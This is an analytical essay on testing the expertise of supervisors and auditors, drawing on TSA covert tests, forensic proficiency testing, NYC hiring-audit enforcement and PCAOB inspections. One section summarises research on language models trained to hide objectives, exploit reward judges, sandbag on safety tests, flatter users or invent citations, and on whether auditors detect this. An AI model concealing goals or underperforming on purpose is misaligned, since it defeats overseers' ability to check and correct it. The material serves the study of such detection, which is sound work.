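*Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, provides a better comparison. The TSA had local airport staff and a team from headquarters carry out the same covert tests. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018. At checkpoints, detection rates were higher in the local staff's tests in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than the TSA's own rules allowed. The rates are classified.

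GAO's observations suggest why. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. The TSA had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of its own performance.

Another TSA office took more care to keep its tests secret. It told the TSA's most senior official at an airport just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because it had no reliable way to stop word from spreading. Staff can also leak details, deliberately or by accident. Defense Daily reported that a message sent over the TSA's internal network described two covert testers, including that they were travelling as a couple. The official responsible tried to recall the message within 14 minutes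 but didn't tell the inspector general that the tests were compromised.

Forensic laboratories face the same problem. Accredited laboratories must test their analysts' proficiency, but most of these tests are "open", meaning the analysts know they are being tested. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the tests also differ from real cases in packaging and paperwork, and analysts may behave differently during them, which could inflate the results. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests as a more precise measure.

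*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced blind quality control in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how evidence normally reaches each section, then made mock cases to match. Each mock case tests the whole process, from receiving the evidence to sending out the report. The centre still runs the open tests that accreditation requires, and they remain useful. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency testing to checking an instrument's calibration, because failing undermines any claim to accuracy even though passing doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field.

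An AI authority could use both announced and blind tests. For a blind test, a cooperative employer might submit a flawed bias audit through the normal channel, with only one or two people at the authority knowing about it. Staff could be told that such tests happen, but not when. An official who catches 90% of faults on an announced test but only 50% in blind cases has the skill but isn't using it, perhaps because of time pressure, so more training is unlikely to help. Training makes more sense if the two rates are equally low.

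Test results also have to reach the people who need them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from a recent round of covert tests to 13 people. The 13 did not include the TSA's leaders, who were supposed to fix the problem.

### Models with a hidden objective

AI researchers have planted faults in models too. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in AI training, even by exploiting the judges' known errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a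 customer would, and did not find it.

This suggests what supervisors can see may matter as much as how skilled they are. Four teams are too few to be sure, especially since each team had different people. The exercise also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so we can't tell how often the teams would have wrongly reported one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether investigators could detect "sandbagging", which is when a model hides what it can do, for example by doing badly on purpose in a safety test. One group at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Any of the five could also have odd but harmless habits meant to mislead the investigators. A second group of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours trying to work out which models were sandbagging.

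The team classified one model out of five correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged all three sound ones, errors that a test counting only detections would have missed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two out of five right, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Taylor and colleagues stress that a single team and a handful of models can't establish an error rate. The team's opponents were also deliberately trying to fool them, which an honest developer wouldn't do. Even so, specialists with weeks of working time between them could not reliably recognize a sound model.

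Exercises like these are hard to repeat, because investigators who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

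The score depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. So a supervisor's score on planted faults could double or halve depending on how the testers planted them. The success rates also look generous because the agent had ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, whereas an official who sent a developer nine false accusations along with one correct one would be doing a poor job.

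Some of the tools failed because the agent didn't use them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of them, the agent never tried it. People may behave differently, but a regulator that buys an inspection tool should still test whether its staff find more faults with it than without.

### Do experts catch more of AI's mistakes?

Most supervisors will have to notice mistakes in an AI's output more often than they have to uncover a secret objective. The best-known experiment on whether experience helps people notice such mistakes comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

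| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a test without planted errors would not have shown the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half the cases wrong, so a manager could not have relied on even an experienced person to correct the AI.

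An AI's explanations don't necessarily help people notice when its advice is wrong. Peh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

In a 2024 study, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared paid human reviewers with models trained to criticise code. The models caught substantially more of the bugs but also raised more false alarms. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. The most valuable skill for an official with a capable AI assistant may therefore be rejecting the assistant's false alarms, and a test can measure this only if it includes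 files without errors.

None of these experiments involved regulators or AI auditors, and they used older or simulated AI. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which may make the remaining ones harder to catch because people who rarely see an error tend to stop expecting one.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Software engineers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted bugs, or 80%, and 8 real ones, the 8 are presumably also about 80% of all real bugs. That would mean there are 10 real bugs and the reviewers missed 2. But if real bugs are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the 8 are 40% of all real bugs, and the reviewers missed 12.

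Any planted-error score relies on the assumption that reviewers catch real errors about as often as planted ones, which is hard to check. Testers can plant only the faults they can think of, and reviewers will probably think of those too. Planting can also leave traces that make a fault easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the models they planted bad behaviour in may be easier to audit than models that picked it up gradually in ordinary training.

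Skill at finding one type of fault may not carry over to others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters and similar shapes for a rare T or O. The researchers sometimes planted extra targets and told the students afterwards where they had been. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. When all were Os, they improved only at finding Os. The more often a target appeared among the planted ones, the more the students improved at finding it.

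Eye tracking in a follow-up experiment suggested why. Planting targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but they didn't look at more of the screen. If the effect is similar in audit work, an authority that keeps planting ratios based on tiny samples will make reviewers better at spotting tiny samples but not at noticing missing applicants.

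Planted cases may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases are mainly useful for measuring performance, which a second reader can't do as directly because nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

Even good test material also becomes less useful as its answers become known. Sheshadri et al. and Taylor et al. have published their models, which lets other researchers build on the work, but a candidate could now look up the answers. An authority's own files would stay secret for longer, though probably not for many years if colleagues discuss them.

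An authority can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. It could take some of the planted faults from real audits that later turned out to be wrong, disguising the employer, and ask outsiders to devise others without consulting the unit's own trainers. It should retire files after a few uses and report results separately for each type of fault. For example, one official might catch 9 of 10 tiny samples and 2 of 10 cases of missing applicants, while a colleague catches 5 tiny samples and 6 cases of missing applicants. Their totals are the same, but only the first should be kept off audits where missing applicants are the main risk.

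## Outside checks of an institution's finished work

An institution's finished reviews are useful evidence of its expertise, because staff usually did the work without expecting anyone to repeat it. In re-performance, a second body repeats some of these reviews and compares the results. The faults in these reviews are real rather than planted, but nobody knows in advance how many there are, and the second body can also be wrong. Outsiders have checked the work of a regulator in New York City and of the largest American audit firms. They have also begun to check how AI developers oversee their own systems. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its AI agents that July (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

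### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't set a minimum result, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

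The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

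Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits to employers.

If all 17 problems are real and include the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. But nobody has established how many are real. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate all the potential violations. The Comptroller's staff also knew the department's conclusions, and their job was to look for shortcomings. Even if only six of the 17 problems are real, the department missed at least five.

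The Comptroller's staff also tested how the city handles complaints by calling its 311 hotline, posing as members of the public. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that there were only 12 calls, nine of which did not get through. With so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

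The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and most of the test complaints got lost.

### Did the department lack expertise or not use it?

The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when it decided whether the 32 companies had broken the law. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

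This suggests that much of the expertise was available but unused. The Comptroller's office audits all kinds of agencies, so a careful reader without rare technical skills could probably have found many of the problems. Checking whether an employer has posted its results takes no statistics, though judging whether the data support them is harder. The published summaries of the Comptroller's audit don't give the number of problems of each type.

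Still, officials have to know enough to realise when they need help. An official who sees a ratio of 0.80 and thinks the case is simple won't call the technology office. And nobody has shown that the technology office would have found the 17 problems if the department had asked.

The city could test this fairly cheaply by giving the department's reviewers 30 new bias audits that outside specialists have already examined. The reviewers would check ten as they did before, ten with the workbook, and ten with the workbook and a colleague from the technology office. If the workbook alone raised the hit rate from 10% to 60%, the department would mainly need to enforce its own procedures. If the rate rose only with the colleague's help, the department would need to hire such a person or borrow one regularly. If the rate stayed at 10% throughout, that would suggest that the city lacks the expertise.

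*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that since the audit the department has gained more money, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expects more sophisticated investigations. It may be right, but more resources don't guarantee better investigations. Repeating the 32-company comparison would show whether the department now finds more faults.

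The Comptroller follows up on earlier audits. One follow-up, on how city agencies govern their own use of AI, found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). The city still relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### What the published bias audits contain

The companies in the department's review had hired independent auditors, and outsiders have also checked those auditors' work. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took six researchers hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits, published in 44 reports by 11 known auditors.

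Some of the faults were elementary. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, although both numbers were in the same table. The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there isn't enough data on real applicants, and some audits did. But at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Results like these may be unrelated to how the tool treats real people.

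Other irregularities are less clearly the auditor's fault. Under the law, the comparison group for an impact ratio is always the one with the highest selection rate, so the ratio should never exceed 1, but at least one ratio did in 54% of the audits. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, if a tool selects all four applicants from a small group, one auditor may compare everyone with that group, while another may use a different comparison group and report a ratio above 1 for the small one.

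Missing data were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could change each ratio by assuming that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them.

The earlier hiring audit, in which 1,500 applicants didn't state their sex, shows how large the effect can be. If all 1,500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 240 in 2,500, or 9.6%, and the ratio would be 0.32 instead of 0.80. If the tool selected all of these women instead, the ratio would be 2.32.

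Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could analyse this way might fall below 0.80, under an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

Employers and vendors sometimes claimed far more than the audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers couldn't find a published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

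I think the arithmetic errors and random scores are evidence of poor work by some auditors. The missing data are weaker evidence, because the law requires auditors only to state how many people they left out. Even competent auditors will produce weak audits if they follow weak rules. The sample also contains only audits that somebody chose to publish.

### When there is no audit to check

Most employers have published neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* puts the totals at 14 audit reports and 12 notices for the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

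The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

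Some employers probably have an audit that they chose not to post. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. These clients may have been trying to save money. The penalty for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

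Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.80, which is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two findings are compatible because an audit can report many ratios. If 5% of all ratios were below 0.80 and were spread at random, an audit with 15 ratios would have a 54% chance of including at least one of them.

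The Comptroller's comparison tests how well officials read an audit in front of them, but not whether they can find an employer that is hiding one, because the department took its 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller later concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did.

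### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two people review the same material independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Software engineers have used it since the 1990s to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection.

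Suppose one official finds 12 faults in a set of hiring audits and a colleague finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The official found six of the colleague's 10, or 60%. If those 10 are typical of all the faults, the official found about 60% of the total:

total faults ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so about four remain. The colleague found 10 of the 20, or 50%.

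The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19. The margin of error runs from 16, the number they have already found, to about 25.

The method assumes that a fault one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find than any other fault, which is rarely true. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 10 obvious faults and a 10% chance of catching each of 10 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds about 10 faults, and about eight are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 12, so each reviewer seems to have caught about 82% of the faults but actually caught about half of the 20.

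Shared blind spots can make the estimate even more flattering. If neither reviewer in the first example ever asked how recruiters use a ranking, and this hid another 16 faults, the real total would be 36 but the formula would still give 20. The official would seem to have found 60% of the faults when the true share was 33%. Two officials who had the same training, use the same checklist or rely on the same AI assistant are likely to miss the same things.

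The estimate can also be too high if, for example, a lawyer and a statistician review the same files and each looks only for problems in their own field, because they will have few findings in common. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen each list without adding much to the overlap. Someone should check the findings before counting them, and decide when two differently worded notes describe the same fault.

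The New York figures can't support such an estimate. The department found only one problem, so the overlap with the Comptroller's list can only be zero or one. If the overlap is one, the formula gives a total of 17, which is the Comptroller's own count, and if it is zero, the formula gives no answer.

An authority could get better figures by having two officials separately review one file in ten and submit their findings before discussing them. The two officials in each pair should have different backgrounds and use different tools. Even then, I would treat the result as the highest plausible hit rate, unless the two have clearly divided the work.

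### Re-checking American auditors every year

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) rechecks finished work on a much larger scale. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created it to supervise the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects the firms with 100 or more such clients, and it inspects those with fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors reread parts of the files from a sample of finished audits and publish the results. The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

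The latest reports on the largest firms, published on 13 August 2026, show a remarkable improvement at the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC):

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook) gives 2025 deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The rates were much higher at the two next-largest firms, at 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. The PCAOB had earlier reported that the rate across all the firms it inspected fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024.

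The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) warns that the board doesn't inspect a representative sample and that its results aren't necessarily comparable between years or firms. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, inspectors chose 48 because they seemed risky and 12 at random. A specialist team picked the other four for its work on current risks.

Risky audits might contain more deficiencies than others, which would make the published rate too high for the firm's work as a whole, but the random samples are too small to settle the matter. In 2025, all three of Deloitte's deficient audits were among the risky ones. None of the 12 randomly selected audits was deficient, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. In 2023, 9 of the 42 risky audits and 3 of the other 14 were deficient, which is 21% in both cases.

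Inspectors also see only what the auditor kept on file and what the client has made public, with no direct access to the client's books or managers. The board therefore stresses that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Presumably they could also be wrong after a clean inspection. An official who re-checks an AI audit from its paperwork would have the same problem, because applicants the auditor never knew about won't be in the file.

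A change in the inspectors is the hardest explanation to rule out. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, raises this possibility in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He calculates that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been about 17% if the improvement since 2022 had continued at the same pace. The rate instead fell from 20% to 8%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000.

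Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in a secret process before publication. Kramer suspects that the board removed some of its staff's findings, though he admits this is speculation. He points out that the four reports' dates span nine weeks, while the previous year's reports were all dated the same day.

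Better auditing could also explain at least part of the fall, since the Big Four had already improved in 2024. Kramer complained that the board had published no study of the improvement. In October the board released a staff report, which *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as showing progress across a broad range of firms. But a report by the inspectors' own organisation can't show whether they have become more lenient. Inspectors still found high deficiency rates at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, which is evidence against general leniency but not against leniency towards the biggest firms.

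Other countries didn't see the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025. The rise makes the American figures look unusual, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because the survey covers different audits and regulators.

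The PCAOB could test whether audits have improved or its inspectors' standard has changed by mixing some files from 2023 into a current round of inspections. The inspectors would have to be people who hadn't seen the old files and didn't know what their predecessors had concluded, and the board would have to record their findings before anyone could negotiate to have them removed. If they found deficiencies in about 26% of the old Big Four files, the auditors would seem to have improved. If they found them in only 8%, the standard must have changed. The test would be particularly useful now because Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reports plans for a new inspection programme, which will make the old and new rates even harder to compare.

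An AI authority could do the same with its own reviews. If it keeps 50 old files with their original findings, it can slip a few into each year's work and see whether its reviewers are becoming stricter or more lenient.

### Giving every auditor the same item

Re-performance usually compares two bodies at a time. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to many bodies and compares all their results. Medical and chemical laboratories do this routinely. ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard revised in 2023, sets requirements for the organisers. A typical round works as follows:

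1. The organiser prepares the items and checks that they are similar enough, and stable enough, for every participant to be examining the same thing.
2. Participants examine them with their usual methods. The organiser takes steps to stop them from sharing answers.
3. The organiser sets a reference value, which may come from how the item was made, from an expert laboratory or from the participants' own results.
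4. Each participant gets a score and can see how it compares with the others, usually without learning their names.

For numerical results, the score is often

z = (participant's result − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

Scores between −2 and 2 are usually acceptable, scores between 2 and 3 in either direction are a warning, and scores beyond 3 in either direction call for action. Suppose the auditors of New York's hiring tools all received the same applicant records, with a correct impact ratio of 0.80 and an allowed spread of 0.02. An auditor who reported 0.81 would score 0.5, and one who reported 0.85 would score 2.5, a warning. An auditor who reported 0.90 would score 5, perhaps because they had chosen a different comparison group.

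This would help show whether different results come from the tools or the auditors. The 116 published audits can't show that when two auditors report different ratios for different tools. The organiser could ask for written findings as well as a number, then count hits and false alarms, as in a test with planted errors.

Reference values based on the participants' own results can be wrong if most participants make the same mistake. If nine of ten auditors wrongly drop the same group of applicants, the average will reflect their error, and the one auditor who kept the applicants will get the worst score. It is safer for the organiser to construct the records, so that the correct ratio follows from the data.

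An organiser can send every participant an identical copy of an AI model whose weights are public, but a model accessed over the internet may change between tests. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. The organiser would have to fix the version and settings, and ask for enough repeated runs to distinguish differences between testers from chance.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

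Government bodies that test advanced AI have taken some steps in this direction. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024 and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run several joint exercises. The first three were:

| Date | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up claims and use of several languages |
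| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Two models with public weights, on harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine; Singapore led on data leaks and fraud, Britain on cybersecurity | AI agents based on several models, on tasks from public benchmarks |

The February exercise is the most informative about differences in results. Participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Both a language model and people marked the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and agreement between the automated and human markers also varied. The participants recommended culturally appropriate translations, more thorough testing of the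 automated marker's instructions, and clearer guidelines for the human markers.

In the July exercise, participants deliberately focused on how to test agents rather than on how well the agents did. That was sensible, because small testing choices, such as how many steps an agent may take, can change whether it completes a task.

The exercises were not proficiency tests of the institutes, because they aimed to improve shared methods and had no reference answers against which to score each institute. In the language exercise, a lower score in Telugu than in French could come from the model, the translation or the people marking the answers.

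Several of the institutes could separate these causes by independently marking the same 200 English answers from the model. If one institute judged 10% unsafe and another 16%, the gap would come entirely from the markers. A panel could then examine the answers they disagreed on to find out whether one had missed real problems or the other had raised false alarms.

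## Measuring expertise when the right answer is unknown

Tests with planted errors and comparisons with a reference result only work if someone knows the right answer, and for many questions about advanced AI, nobody does. For example, a developer might submit a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) claiming that an AI agent couldn't evade the company's monitoring. Experts may disagree about the argument, and using the system may not show who is right. Suppose the chance of a disaster in the first year is 1% if the safety case is sound and 10% if it is unsound. A year without a disaster would then raise the probability that the case was sound from 50% to only 52%.

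An authority still has to decide whose opinion of the safety case to trust.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes of confident people, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions under which experience produces intuition that others can trust. The environment has to be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens, and people need to be able to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

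Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific cases and found cues that no textbook had listed, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Political experts who make long-term forecasts don't meet the first condition. In a study by Philip Tetlock, they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

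Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. An authority could make a milder version of this mistake by investigating only the firms that an official distrusts. Any faults it found would be at those firms, and the official would feel vindicated even if the other firms were just as bad.

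Professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at judging signs of fraud. An official who recalculates selection rates in a bias audit can find out the same day whether the figures are right. If the same official reviews four safety cases a year, for models that are obsolete within months, there is little to learn from, and ten years in the job may not help much, though the official may feel that it has. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and remained convinced that he understood each one, even though the training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

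These conclusions are about intuition, though, and a good reviewer examines a safety case slowly, step by step. An authority can test some of that work by planting errors in the case, because a missing step in an argument is a flaw whatever happens later. The two conditions matter most for judgements that cannot be tested this way, such as whether a model that behaved honestly in tests will also be honest in new situations.

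### Rating the same case twice

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise that needs no right answers. It builds on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, so they called it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's ratings differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge rates the same case again. For n cases, each rated r times, the usual formulas are:

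discrimination = r × Σ(case average − overall average)² ÷ (n − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(rating − case average)² ÷ (n × (r − 1))

Suppose three officials rate the risk in three safety cases from 1 to 10, and a month later rate disguised copies of the same cases:

| Official | Case X | Case Y | Case Z | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 10 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
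| B | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| C | 10, 9 | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 32 | 0.5 | 64 |

With many cases, someone who rated at random would get a ratio of about 1. B's ratings move by four points between readings and hardly separate the cases, so the authority has good reason not to rely on B. C has by far the best ratio, but if Z is the most dangerous system, C has ranked the cases exactly backwards, perhaps because C finds long documents reassuring and Z's is the longest. Anyone who consistently applies a bad rule will do well on this measure. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it.

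The ratio is therefore better for ruling people out than for choosing them. That is still useful, because inconsistency can make judgements much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge, from personality tests, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained only the clinicians' own rules, so the clinicians had probably applied those rules inconsistently.

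An authority could fit a formula like this to an official's past ratings without knowing any right answers. However, it would first have to reduce each safety case to a few numbers, which would leave out most of its argument.

AI makes the ratio easy to inflate. A model can be set up to give the same document the same score every time, which makes the inconsistency zero and the ratio infinite. An official who simply passed on the model's scores would therefore be rated as highly expert.

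### Weighting experts by their record on other questions

Nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their risk from past accidents alone, so they often ask experts for estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining such estimates, called the classical model, and set it out in a 1991 book. The experts answer the questions under study and also "seed" questions from the same field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

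The first score is for calibration. On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 true value below the range, 9 in its lower part, 9 in its upper part and 1 above it. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern through bad luck. If the misses split evenly between too high and too low, it falls very steeply:

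| True values outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts with very poor calibration get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weight more, because it can vary by a factor of thousands while informativeness usually varies much less. One or two experts often end up with nearly all the weight, which can be awkward to explain to the others.

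An AI authority could easily find seed questions. It could ask how many of 500 harmful requests a particular model answered in an unpublished test, or how often an AI agent got past a monitor in a series of trials.

Cooke's method seems to beat a plain average, but researchers dispute how reliably. To check it fairly, they calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. In 2017, Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, and the weighted estimates did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of them. In an earlier check by Robert Clemen, Cooke's method did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, which Cooke argued is biased against his method.

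Both checks are also limited because they can test the weights only on more seed questions. Someone who is well calibrated about this year's test results might still be badly overconfident about whether a future model could deceive its monitors.

### Forecasts

The answer to a forecast also becomes known eventually, but nobody can look it up beforehand. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

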